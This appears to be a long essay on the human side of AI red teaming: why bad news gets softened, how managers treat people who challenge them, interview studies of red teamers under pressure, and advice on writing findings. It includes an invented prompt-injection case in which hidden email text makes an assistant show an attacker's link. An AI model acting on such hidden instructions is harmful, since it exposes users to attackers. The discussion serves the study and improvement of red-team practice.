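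The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for its addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. People who found the cards sent on more of those with good news, but only when the news was important. The pattern did not appear in Madrid. The finders had nothing to gain or lose by sending a card on, and they couldn't see the recipient's reaction. It would be worrying if the same were true of red-team findings, because people would then be most reluctant to pass on bad news when it was important.

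More recent work suggests that people are reluctant to deliver bad news partly out of kindness. In an experiment reported in *It’s More Than Self-Presentation*, 309 participants had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news, whichever channel the recipient had used. The results were more consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient than with a wish to look good. A written ticketing system may therefore not solve the problem, even if it spares everyone an awkward conversation.

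Red teamers should suffer from this less than most employees, because reporting bad news is their job and silence would look like failure. They may still soften the wording. The greater risk probably comes later, when a finding passes from an engineer to a manager and then to an executive. Each of them can leave something out, and none of them has the red team's duty to report it. If this is right, it's a reason to let the executive read the red team's own words. But this is an extrapolation, because these experiments involved a single messenger and not a chain of colleagues.

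### Disliking the messenger

People who deliver bad news have reason to expect a cool reception. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019; a different paper from the one on outsiders) reports eleven experiments on people who announce bad news they did not cause.

In *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*, Warren (2019) describes several experiments on bearers of bad news. In one, participants could win an extra $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number, odd or even, from a hat. The assistant then handed the number to a colleague, whose only role was to read it out. Participants who lost rated this colleague as less likeable than winners did. In another experiment, participants imagined learning the results of a skin biopsy from one nurse while a second nurse waited to book their next appointment. When the news was bad, only the nurse who delivered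 it became less likeable.

Participants disliked the messenger more when the news was unexpected or seemed to make no sense. Those who imagined a three-hour flight delay especially disliked the airline employee who announced it if another plane had been given their departure slot. By the same reasoning, an engineer who first hears of a serious flaw the day before launch may resent the tester more than one who has known for weeks that the tester was worried about that part of the system. This is a guess from a different setting, but there are other reasons to warn engineers early.

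John and colleagues also had some participants bet 50 cents on whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would contain an odd or even number of words. Those who lost tended to think the researcher who told them had hoped they would lose. John and colleagues then varied the messenger's motives separately from the news, and found that people disliked the bearer of bad news less when they knew the messenger meant well. Based on this finding, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Simple Way to Make Giving Feedback Easier* advises stating one's good intentions before criticising.

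Unlike the nurse, who didn't cause the cancer, a red teamer went looking for the flaw and may have spent a week making the product fail. An engineer who suspects the red teamer of wanting to find a flaw is right, because that is the red teamer's job. A statement of goodwill may therefore be less convincing than it was in the experiments, especially if the company rewards red teamers for severe findings.

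The experiments mainly measured how much people liked the messenger, though one also found that people thought the messenger less competent. John and colleagues suggest that people who dislike a messenger may then refuse useful help. That would matter a great deal to a red team, but an engineer can dislike a tester and still fix the bug. The experiments all come from a single team of researchers, so their agreement is reassuring but less persuasive than a replication by people with no stake in the result.

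### How managers judge people who challenge them

A manager's judgement can do a red team more harm than a stranger's dislike. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) reports one field study and two experiments comparing employees who challenge current practice with employees who speak up to support it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises all three.

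The field study covered 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. Managers who challenged more tended to get worse performance ratings, and those who offered support got better ones. This can't show that challenging caused the low ratings, because the manager of a badly run restaurant may be rated poorly for that and also have more to complain about.

In one experiment, Burris asked 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals to act as managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported the existing way of doing things. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less inclined to adopt the challenger's ideas. The sample was small, and the participants were judging someone they had only read about.

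In the other experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a bookstore chain's new music department. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) appears to describe the same experiment. Everyone received facts that made one plan look best, but one member of each team also had facts showing that another plan was better, and was told to speak up. The researchers recorded the discussions and counted the statements that challenged or supported the inferior plan. The more a member challenged it, the lower the team leader rated them and the less willing the leader was to endorse their ideas.

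Having the facts evidently gave students little protection, which is uncomfortable for anyone who expects a correct finding to be enough. But the number of challenges partly reflects how each student chose to behave. A student who explained the facts badly might have had to repeat the objection, and the leader might have rated that student lower for the poor explanation. The leader also could not rerun an attack and watch the plan fail.

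Burris's measure of endorsement has a further problem. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of 238 studies of what happens after employees speak up, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) point out that the scale mixes managers' opinion of an idea with their willingness to act on it. Its items cover both whether the comments are valuable and whether the manager would take them to a superior. A low score could therefore mean that the manager thought the employee was wrong, or that the manager agreed but would do nothing. A red team would respond to the first with better evidence and to the second by finding someone with a budget.

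Nieberle and Fladerer also distinguish suggestions for improvement from warnings about harm, and say that people may miss the good intentions behind a warning because it makes them defensive. Giving warnings can also drain the speaker, even when nobody retaliates. In two studies that followed employees over time, making suggestions left them less depleted, while giving warnings left them more depleted. Warnings make up most of a red team's work, but most studies in the review either examined a single occasion or surveyed people once, so they can't show how a manager's reaction changes over a year of warnings from the same person.

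A more recent pair of studies supports part of Burris's account. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) reports a field study of 315 pairs of leaders and employees in China, who completed three surveys over six weeks, and an experiment with 528 American adults who imagined being a corporate leader. In both, leaders gave less autonomy and responsibility to employees who challenged them, apparently because the leaders felt threatened. Employees who also did a lot to help the leader, for example with a heavy workload, were an exception, and leaders didn't find their challenges threatening. The experiment varied the employee's behaviour at random, so the result can't be explained just by helpful people being more tactful, but participants were only saying what they would do in an imaginary company.

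Other researchers have found that people benefit from speaking up. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes an online survey, a scenario experiment and a laboratory experiment with teams. In all three, people who spoke up gained status. In a field study of 335 restaurant managers and over 7,000 employees, described in FIU's *Are you speaking up and being heard*, Burris and other colleagues found that supervisors generally thought better of employees who spoke up.

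Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. A person who challenges a plan may look better than one who says nothing and worse than one who praises it. Iowa State University's *How you speak up at work can affect whether you’re picked* is consistent with this, reporting that people who speak supportively are more likely to be recruited to project teams than people who challenge. A red teamer can't stay silent, and regular praise would defeat the purpose of the job. When the same manager rates red teamers and product engineers, the relevant comparison is with people who praise, which is unfavourable to red teamers.

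In research at the University of Maryland's business school, Park, Tangirala and Hussain found that managers who ask for input may give employees too little credit for providing it. The research included a field study and an experiment with nearly 1,000 working professionals. A manager can see criticism as something the employee was merely asked to supply. A red team's best findings could also get too little credit, since its boss has asked for criticism, although the research concerned ordinary employees, whose job descriptions don't include criticism.

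A good relationship with the manager doesn't guarantee a hearing either. *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships*, from the University of Notre Dame, reports that employees who felt close to their leaders did not raise more concerns and that those leaders were not more receptive, though the researchers had expected both. This weakens the argument that a red team should befriend the builders to be heard, but the study didn't examine red teams, and closeness may still help them in other ways, such as learning where to look. Practical help has better experimental support than friendship. For a red team, that could mean writing the test that reproduces a bug or taking on some of the checking before a launch. It can do both without helping to design the fix that it will later have to judge.

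## Interviews with red teamers: pressure, rank and late testing

Researchers have interviewed red teamers to learn what happens when they test real products and answer to a boss. The most relevant study, *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), draws on interviews in China with 17 people who test generative AI or work closely with those who do.

They describe three patterns that weaken a red team. In organisational resistance, a company refuses to make the changes needed to address a serious finding. In organisational "mediocracy", the company is willing to act but removes only the worst harms, usually to satisfy a regulator. In organisational inertia, the red team finds little because the company has arranged the work in a way that discourages the team from looking hard, not because the system is safe.

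### Who the interviewees were

Ren and colleagues recruited people through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. Eight interviewees worked for technology companies, some as engineers or managers with other duties. Two were contractors who tested other organisations' systems, two worked on government projects, and five were university researchers. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the remaining 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

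The interviewees described a typical day, how they chose their attacks, how they dealt with other departments after finding a risk, and how harmful material affected them. Two coders then read some of the transcripts independently, labelled passages with short descriptions called codes, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team sorted its 266 codes into 31 categories and then into broader themes. This method is good for finding problems that nobody had thought to ask about, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers also defined the three patterns themselves, and another team might have divided the same interviews differently.

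The sample is better suited to questions about attacking models than to questions about disagreements inside companies. A university researcher can explain how to attack a model but has probably never had to tell a product director that a launch should wait. People in their first year of work may also mistake an ordinary argument about priorities for suppression of a finding, or overlook real suppression because they assume every company works that way.

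### Late testing and resistance

Eleven interviewees reported that testing began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. One contractor recalled that his boss implied at the start of a test that the red team shouldn't be too harsh. On the fifth day, the boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

Another contractor tested weather-prediction software. His team first got the system to produce reports of imaginary weather disasters, some with entertaining details, and the leaders liked them enough to consider using them for publicity on social media. Then the team broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. According to the contractor, they wanted the blue team to win, and various managers later hinted that his team's way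 of testing was "unsustainable". The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture.

The leaders enjoyed the red team's work only while it threatened nothing, but stopping the attacks may have been sensible. If the sensors were in live use, pausing them could have harmed people who relied on the forecasts, and a careful manager would also have stopped the test. Leaving the flaw out of the record afterwards would have been improper, but the contractor's account doesn't make clear whether that happened.

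Late findings are more likely to meet resistance because engineers build each part of a system on earlier decisions. Suppose the designers of the email assistant want it to open links. If a red teamer objects while the assistant is still a diagram, the team only has to redraw the diagram. Six months later, engineers have written code that depends on opening links, designers have built screens around it, and sales staff have shown it to customers. Raising the same objection then puts that work and the launch date at risk, and implies that whoever approved the design made a mistake. A flaw that needs only a new filter causes less trouble, however late it is found, because little else depends on the filter.

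Ren and colleagues attribute some of the resistance to sunk costs, the money and effort a company has already spent. The company can't recover these whether or not it repairs the flaw, so they are a bad reason to leave it alone. The costs of rework and delay still lie ahead, though, and a manager who weighs them against the harm may reasonably accept a flaw in September that was worth repairing in March. The boss who wanted the blue team to win, by contrast, was trying to change the test result, which would have left nobody with an accurate result to weigh.

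This explanation of resistance is plausible, but the interviews can't confirm it because Ren and colleagues describe no team that tested early and met less resistance. Late testing and resistance might both have the same cause, such as managers who never took safety seriously.

The two most vivid cases also come from contractors. A contractor's boss usually has a client to keep, which can undermine the independence that should come from working for a separate firm. The clearest example from inside a company is much milder. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said its early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, which brought a lot of pressure. Her colleagues had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

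The pressure doesn't appear to be confined to China. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of leading AI companies, describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a system early so that it can launch on time. The paper uses this as an argument for independent audits and includes no interviews of its own. In *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), Pentest-Tools.com reports a June survey of 158 security practitioners, of whom 49.4% test AI systems only when a stakeholder specifically asks, which makes early testing difficult. The company sells testing tools, so it has an interest in showing that others test too little.

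### Six juniors and seventeen senior engineers

On one government project, six junior red teamers tested a system that seventeen senior engineers defended. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues argue that such teams have little influence because they are small and their members have low rank.

Rank probably matters more. An intern who reports that a senior engineer's design is broken is contradicting somebody who knows the system better and whose good opinion could lead to a permanent job. If the engineer replies that no real attacker would try that attack, the intern may not know enough to answer. Even a working demonstration doesn't settle whether the attack matters, and people tend to defer to the more experienced person on that question.

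The relative size of the teams matters mainly because disputes take time. Someone has to reproduce each contested finding, answer the objections and test the repair, and seventeen engineers can raise objections faster than six testers can answer them. The contractor whose boss wanted the blue team to win also described social pressure from being outnumbered, as the blue team usually had more people involved throughout a test.

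The evidence on size is weaker than Ren and colleagues suggest. They describe red teams as consistently small, yet their list of participants includes one from a team of 20 to 30 and another from a team of 50. Builders normally outnumber testers because building takes more work, and six testers for seventeen engineers isn't obviously too few. The study also doesn't compare small teams of senior people with large teams of juniors, which would be needed to separate the effects of team size from those of seniority.

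A small team can sometimes make up for its size. The same contractor needed a lot of convincing misinformation for an attack but had few good examples. He had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions, and his colleagues adopted the method. He said that the red team eventually began to lead the exercises, which the blue team had led before. This is one man's account of his own idea, and most of the others had less luck with automation. Eleven of fifteen had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on them, saying they were inaccurate or didn't fit their needs.

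### Testing from a list

A company that mainly wants to satisfy a regulator can give its red team a list of terms to test for. One outside expert, invited by a government project to test a chatbot, received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. His team wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, four people checked a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each covered a different set of keywords, and they discussed only the assigned words.

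A keyword search misses any harm that an AI system can express in ordinary language. One interviewee, who managed an AI product for schools, worried about content that was misleading but not offensive. A confident but wrong explanation of a science problem contains no banned words, so the search would not flag it.

An employee of an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. She said being the safest would mean a worse experience for customers. Ren and colleagues add that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders use their scarce computing power to make models more capable instead of testing them. Their evidence for this is largely the same employee's view of how Microsoft and Baidu operate, and she worked for neither.

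One company in the study, which was developing an AI for psychological therapy, did more than the minimum. It arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress. An engineer there described this as a duty, because the users were helping the company test its system.

Lists also narrow the search where no regulator has imposed them. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people, and the interviews they quote took place in 2023. One practitioner liked having a list of known risks because testers then knew what to check, but he had noticed people fall back on the list even when the organisers encourage them to look further. Other interviewees preferred open-ended instructions, which leave room for harms that nobody has named yet.

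Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, found something similar among 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Ten had reused existing collections, adopting someone else's definition of harm along with the prompts and rarely questioning it. One chose a collection because earlier papers had used it, so the results could be compared fairly. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

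So a red team may stick to a list because it saves work and makes results comparable, not only because its managers are cynical. Telling testers to be more ambitious probably won't achieve much if they drift back to the list. It would be better for some testers to work without ever seeing the list while others test for the known harms.

### Early involvement and predictable attacks

Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams early, when engineers are less likely to see criticism as an attack on finished work, and keeping them involved throughout development. But early involvement would also give red teamers more knowledge of how the developers trained the model. One interviewee said that red teamers with this knowledge look for bugs along the same lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative".

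The warning comes from a university researcher describing red teamers in general, so it is weak evidence about what happens inside companies. But some of the people Singh and colleagues interviewed had the same worry. They said testers need some familiarity with how a model works to know where to start, but that too much makes them complacent and leads them to concentrate on the kinds of failure they already know.

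Testers can also become predictable to the builders. Ren and colleagues point out that if defenders see the red team's categories of attack in advance, they strengthen the system against those categories. This helps users, but the test then reveals much less about every other kind of attack. Predictability also pushes red teams to look for new attacks. The expert with the keyword list recalled a manager telling the team to use its imagination and skip any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. The manager was assuming this, and a mistake could be serious, since published attacks are the first thing an unskilled attacker will try.

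Most of the practitioners in Singh and colleagues' study thought red teaming worked best before release but after the other assessments, contrary to the advice to start early. One explained that the application and its use are clear only then. Another said that her team ran a full exercise only for major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments. A third argued that red teams exist to find what nobody has considered, and that much of what AI companies call red teaming is routine checking that somebody should have done already.

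Singh and colleagues' interviewees mostly focused on when a test reveals the most, while Ren and colleagues focused on when a company is most willing to act on the result. Both can be right. Testing a finished email assistant shows exactly which links it will open and whose mail it can read, but by then it is hard to change. Changes are easier at the design stage, but a red teamer has nothing to attack yet and can only argue that a feature looks dangerous.

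Majumdar and colleagues mention "violet teaming", which combines the red team's search for risks with the blue team's work on solutions. Several of the Chinese interviewees already had jobs like this, simulating attacks and suggesting repairs. Combining the roles brings criticism closer to the design, but it makes the problem of predictable attacks worse.

A more promising arrangement is to give the early and late work to different people. One or two red teamers could join the design discussions, ask what the system will be able to reach, and write down the attacks they expect. Before release, colleagues who had not joined those discussions would attack the finished system without being told how its defences work. When they ran out of ideas, they would read the design documents and try again. If the second round turned up serious flaws the first had missed, the company would know that inside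 knowledge was useful. If the later team broke the system in a way the early reviewers had never thought of, that would suggest familiarity had narrowed the reviewers' thinking. The builders shouldn't see the later team's plan of attack until the test is over.

Nobody in these studies tried this arrangement, and a team of four interns couldn't staff it. A smaller team could get part of the benefit by having each tester write a list of attacks before reading anything about the design. Either way, some serious flaws will appear late because they arise only when all the parts run together. A company that leaves no time between the final test and the launch in effect decides in advance to reject any finding that needs a large repair.

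Late findings about an underlying model, as opposed to a product built on it, can also inform the next model, if someone keeps them and has the authority to raise them before training starts. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees thought that red-team results might contribute to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but would never justify the enormous cost of retraining it from scratch. Another argued that a company like OpenAI shouldn't start training GPT-5 until it had dealt with what red teamers found in GPT-4.

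### Unpleasant work and turnover

Some red teamers spend their days reading or looking at violent and pornographic material. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support, and one contractor said testers had to look after their own mental health. At the e-commerce company, the team that tested for AI-generated pornography was at first mostly men. One resigned after telling a colleague that the work was affecting his private life. Managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

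This probably harms a red team's influence as well as its members. When experienced testers leave, their replacements have less standing with the engineers and don't know which flaws the team reported last year. Senior people are also unlikely to want work that managers hand to whoever will put up with it.

Direct evidence on red teamers is scarce. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) found poor workplace support and barriers to promotion among people who handle harmful content, but only nine of its 67 survey respondents did any red teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was little research on the psychological effects of red teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that the role itself adds to the strain, because red teamers must repeatedly act as a malicious person. If so, filters that blur disturbing pictures will help only a little.

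### The people nobody interviewed

Ren and colleagues didn't interview the other side of any dispute they report. The engineers on the weather project might have said that the contractors went beyond what the client had agreed to, and the product director at the clothing app might have said that the red team kept simulating conditions few customers would ever meet. Readers can't rule out either explanation from the testers' accounts alone.

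People at different levels can give very different accounts of the same kind of work. For its *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026), Cobalt surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners. It asked whether their organisations were meeting service-level agreements, which in security work typically set deadlines for repairs. Of the leaders, 57% said yes, compared with only 15% of the practitioners. Cobalt sells security tests, and the survey doesn't establish which group was right, but it suggests that a study based only on testers will be more negative than one based only on their managers.

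Red teamers at companies are also hard to recruit for interviews. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry and only three agreed, so their sample is largely doctoral students. Some of the contract testers in Singh and colleagues' study had signed confidentiality agreements that made them cautious about what they discussed. Those who do speak may be unusually unhappy with their employers, or they may work for companies with less to hide, so it isn't clear which way the interviews are biased.

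The study's Chinese setting also limits how widely its findings apply. Keyword lists compiled by government agencies are part of how China controls online content, and a developer elsewhere may have no equivalent. The link between late testing and expensive repairs should hold in any country, because it depends on how people build software. Whether a junior tester can safely contradict a senior engineer depends much more on the company and local habits, and 17 interviews in one country can't show how much that varies.

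## Interviews on criticising engineers' work and being heard

Like red teamers, responsible-AI advocates have to tell engineers that their work could hurt somebody, but they usually have no working attack to show. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) asked 22 self-described advocates how they get people to listen. Eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions, six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and eight raised concerns as they came up in other work. Only three worked in engineering or data science.

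Sixteen of the 22 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers. That probably made them more willing to talk about difficult colleagues, but it also means the study mostly describes one company and was partly written by its own staff. The researchers sorted 184 interview excerpts into 14 strategies and matched them to five problems: colleagues had never heard of responsible AI, didn't see how it applied to their product, regarded its advocates as adversaries, couldn't tell whether a feature was risky, or didn't know what to do about a risk.

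The advocates themselves judged which strategies worked. Nobody asked the engineers they had tried to persuade or checked whether a product had changed. This weakness is common in the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. The strategies are best read as advice from experienced people, and some of them suit a red team better than others.

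### Making the harm matter to the builders

Advocates often begin with an example. One advocate liked to tell teams about a past failure that had embarrassed the company, and how the company had dealt with it, so that they could avoid the same trouble. An example saves engineers from working out what a principle means for their product, and they can't easily dismiss a failure at their own company as somebody else's problem.

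An experiment gives this approach some support. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, first spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. The researchers then asked 29 practitioners to look for harms in their own projects, first unaided and then after reading two short stories of harm written by a language model. They randomly gave each person either ordinary stories or stories designed to be more concrete, surprising and severe. On average, people who read the more severe stories spent 16.6 minutes on the task and listed 2.3 harms, compared with 8.3 minutes and 1.3 harms for the others.

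More time and a longer list don't mean that anything was fixed, and the sample was small. The system also picked the stories with the most serious consequences, which helps start a discussion but would be misleading in a red team's report. A red team already has a real failure to show. It should show a typical case alongside the worst one, so that engineers don't discover the difference for themselves.

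Advocates also connect a harm to something the product team already wants. One argued that customers notice when a product is made with care, so responsible design would help it compete. Another suggested finding out who usually briefs a leader on customer feedback and having that person present the concern. Product managers are already responsible for users and revenue, so they don't need a separate argument to fund work on a harm that drives customers away. A third advocate showed teams that they had already reduced a risk without describing it that way, for instance by not running AI on confidential emails. A red team can do the same by asking engineers to extend a protection they chose themselves, which is easier to accept than a new demand.

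*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews from 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. They had little authority over products. One recalled joining a major launch three months before release and getting the message "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Interviewees therefore presented harms as legal risks, product faults or potential scandals. This worked for harms that fitted one of those descriptions, but one product manager saw virtually no way to get fairness work done when there was no legal risk and the work would cost the product a lot. It was also hard to get harms to small groups of users onto the agenda.

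Some of what these interviews describe has since changed. Deng and colleagues report that since 2023 companies have created more specialised jobs and formal procedures for responsible AI. Yet more than 120 of the studies they reviewed, from across the whole period, mention that companies give the work low priority.

The drawback is worse for red teams that study dangerous capabilities. A model that is good at telephone scams harms the people who answer the phone, while the customer may be a scammer who is happy with the product. A red team that has always argued from product quality will have no argument for this case. It needs a severity scale that counts harm to people other than the customer, and managers need to agree to use it before such a finding comes up.

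### Partners who can still say no

One advocate had heard colleagues say that "the RAI people will not be happy" if they did a certain thing. Engineers who see a red team this way have a reason to keep things from it.

Several of the advocates responded by presenting themselves as partners. One told a product team new to the review process, "I'm not here to block you", and offered to help it ship a more responsible product. This is a sensible way to begin, because an engineer worried about a launch date may take in little else until somebody deals with that worry.

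A red teamer often can't honestly promise not to block a launch, however, because some findings are launch-blocking, meaning that somebody has to settle them before release. The first such finding would break the promise, and the engineers would then doubt the red team's other assurances too. It would be better to tell them at the start which results could hold up the launch, and to promise that they'll hear about any such result the same day.

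Advocates were glad to have company policies, which spared them from arguing every case from scratch, and one mentioned a review committee that could stop a product from shipping if it fell below a minimum standard. But many preferred to try something else before invoking policy. One compared policy to a hammer and recommended tapping the nail gently until it holds, in the hope that someone else will drive it in.

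This restraint makes sense because people who act only on a rule tend to do what it requires and then stop. Nahar and colleagues found a team that filled in its risk assessment forms after the fact, only to show clients it had complied. An engineer who has agreed that a flaw matters is more likely to look for related ones. But persuasion takes time, and one interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that a single lawyer citing a regulation can override any number of unhappy executives. A red team can leave the rule out of the first conversation, but its report should name the rule, because otherwise the engineers may reasonably think the repair is optional.

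Computer security advocates try to persuade people to adopt safer habits. Haney and Lutters (2018), in *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*, interviewed 28 of them and found that they had to establish trust first. The advocates also tried to be honest about risks, leave people feeling able to act, and give practical recommendations. A red team could do the same, for example by reporting a flaw along with a step the engineer could take that afternoon to address it.

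*It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull* (Haney, 2019), a talk about the same interviews, quotes a security advocate who thought that manipulating people for their own good was "not wrong". Even if it were ethical, manipulation would be a bad policy for a red team, because engineers who rerun the attack may discover that the team exaggerated.

Software testers have a job closer to a red teamer's, since they also look for faults in colleagues' work. In *Sources of conflict between developers and testers in software development*, Zhang, Stafford and colleagues (2014) analysed 50 conflicts described by professionals and traced them to process, people and communication. Better wording can help with communication, and perhaps with people, but it can't fix process problems such as a tight schedule. In *The impact of conflict judgments between developers and testers in software development*, Zhang,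 Dhaliwal and colleagues (2013) found that conflict was associated with lower opinions of the software's quality and less job satisfaction. The study measured opinions of quality rather than counting defects, and bad software may itself cause conflict. Still, the result is a reason to avoid needless friction.

### Leaving out the label

Some advocates avoid the term "responsible AI" when they talk to product teams. One talks about "good UX" (user experience) instead. Another drops the vocabulary when people would rather campaign against the exercise than do it, and asks them to imagine that a year has passed and three specific things have happened, then discuss how to make those things less likely. People who would resist an ethics workshop may be happy to talk about what could go wrong with their product.

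The technique suits red teams, whose jargon can also put people off. "The assistant shows users a stranger's link" is clearer than "indirect prompt injection", and it gives an engineer no category to dispute. But listeners may still supply a label that the speaker leaves out. One advocate built a presentation for an executive around what customers wanted. The executive took it as an accusation that the company's technology was racist and kept returning to that.

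A more serious objection is that even when the technique succeeds, removing the issue's name can hide the issue. Suppose a tool that summarises job applications leaves out more of women's experience than men's, and the red team records this as "inconsistent summary quality". The engineers may fix it without an argument, but they may also rank it with the cosmetic complaints, and a lawyer who later searches the records for discrimination won't find it.

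Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed deliberately used product language to keep moral questions out of sight and so avoid a dispute. One also described the harm of blocking or altering outputs because of certain identity terms. This lowers the company's risk of offending somebody, but it also erases the people those terms describe. If the problem is recorded as "offensive outputs", blocking them looks like a complete fix.

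Red teams can avoid most of this by treating the conversation with engineers separately from the written finding. The tester can tell the engineers that the summaries leave things out and show them two applications side by side. The written finding can have the same plain title but must still list "discrimination" as its category. If the engineers object to the category, they and the tester should argue about it openly, because the category may determine who has to approve the release.

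### A page that others can carry

The people an advocate talks to often can't authorise a fix themselves and have to persuade someone else. One interviewee said sympathetic managers struggle to "carry your message forward" without something tangible, such as a single page, a few slides or a recording, that sets out the problem and a proposal. Another would rather spend an afternoon writing a page for a particular team than send that team to the company's general guidance, because teams sent there just come back with a lot of questions.

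This is probably the most useful of the strategies for a red team. A written page reaches the executive in the red team's own words, even if the people in between are reluctant to pass on bad news. It also spares managers from defending technical details that only the tester understands.

The page should suit the person who will decide. One advocate showed executives a table that used a rating scale they already knew, and all 50 rows were red. When they asked for improvement, the advocate could tell them how much time and how many people it would take. Numbers help, but demanding them can exclude a real concern. Another interviewee's boss wanted research proposals to include how much carbon they would remove, which was impossible to answer. A red team that has run only three trials of a dangerous laboratory procedure should write "unknown" under failure rate, and shouldn't have to invent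 a percentage to be heard.

Research on code review, in which programmers comment on each other's code before it goes into a product, offers advice on how to word criticism. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) draws on review comments from open-source and industrial projects, which people had labelled for usefulness. It advises reviewers to be objective, limit personal pronouns and cite the exact lines they mean. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of people who write research software, the problem reviewers mentioned most was having their criticism misunderstood. Respondents also complained of rude comments that felt like personal attacks. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) mentions earlier work on "destructive criticism", defined as negative feedback that is both unspecific and harsh or sarcastic. Such feedback insults programmers without showing them which line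 is wrong.

### One finding, written twice

The following example is invented. Two weeks before the launch of the email assistant, the red team gets the malicious link to appear, and a tired tester writes:

> Severity: high. The mail team has built an assistant that anyone can hijack. They clearly didn't think about security at all, and we told them about this kind of thing months ago. This is unacceptable. They need to fix it before launch.

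A day later, the tester rewrites it:

> Hidden text in an email can make the assistant show an attacker's link
>
> Severity: high.
>
> To reproduce: On build 212, open the attached email in the test account and ask for a summary.
>
> Failure rate: The link appeared in 14 of 100 attempts, and in 0 of 100 with the hidden text removed. Two of the seven other wordings we tried also worked.
>
> Affected users: Anyone who asks for a summary of an email from outside their organisation. The launch plan covers 40,000 people.
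>
> Uncertainty: The test build has no link filter. We don't know whether the filter in the public version would stop this, or how many users would click.
>
> Proposed owner: The engineering lead for summaries, with advice from the model-training team.
>
> Decision required: By Thursday, the product director should choose between removing links from summaries of outside email, delaying the launch, and accepting the risk in writing. We recommend removing the links. The finding stays open until a retest, which would take two days.

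The new title replaces a judgement of the assistant's builders with a description of what the assistant does. Engineers who read that they "didn't think about security at all" will defend themselves, probably by listing the times they did. Even if they win that argument, the link will still appear. The new version also drops the complaint about the earlier warning. That complaint may be justified, and it belongs in a review of how the company handles warnings, but it doesn't help anyone repair the assistant.

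The steps and the build number let the engineers rerun the attack on the version that failed, and a failure rate replaces the claim that "anyone can hijack" the product. If the attempts were independent, 14 failures in 100 suggest a true rate of roughly 8% to 22% for this email. The rate helps the engineers plan their own test, since someone who tries the email five times has nearly an even chance of seeing no failures. The 100 attempts without the hidden text show that the hidden text causes the failures. The five wordings that didn't work are slight evidence in the product's favour.

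Describing the affected users shows why the finding is a risk and not only a trick. It also lets the builders correct the description. They may know that the first month's users will receive only internal mail, which would be a legitimate reason to lower the rating for the first release.

Stating the uncertainty helps the tester, because the engineers know about the link filter and would have raised it within minutes. Raising it first turns a likely objection into the task of running the attack with the filter on. Red teams can't always run such a test alone. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, one product team didn't give the ethics specialists access to an interface that matched the public product, so the only effective way to audit the product was to write scripts that collected its outputs.

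Proposing an owner, instead of saying "they need to fix it", means a particular person has to accept the job or explain why it belongs to someone else.

The last change replaces a demand with a choice, a deadline and someone entitled to decide. One of the choices is a stopgap, just as the advocates settle for "the next best thing" when a full solution is out of reach. Stopgaps tend to become permanent, though. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees thought that product teams would choose a superficial fix nine times out of ten when the responsible-AI staff weren't involved. In the report, the finding therefore stays open until a retest.

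### When tact changes the finding

The rewritten report is politer than the original, but it is also harder to dismiss, because it contains more evidence and has the same severity rating. A tester who mainly wants to keep the peace might have written this instead:

> Severity: medium. In some cases, the assistant may surface an unexpected link. The team has done great work here and may wish to look at this in a future release.

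This version leaves out the attacker, changes 14 in 100 to "some cases" and presents the decision as a suggestion. Each change could seem polite, but together they give the product director a different finding.

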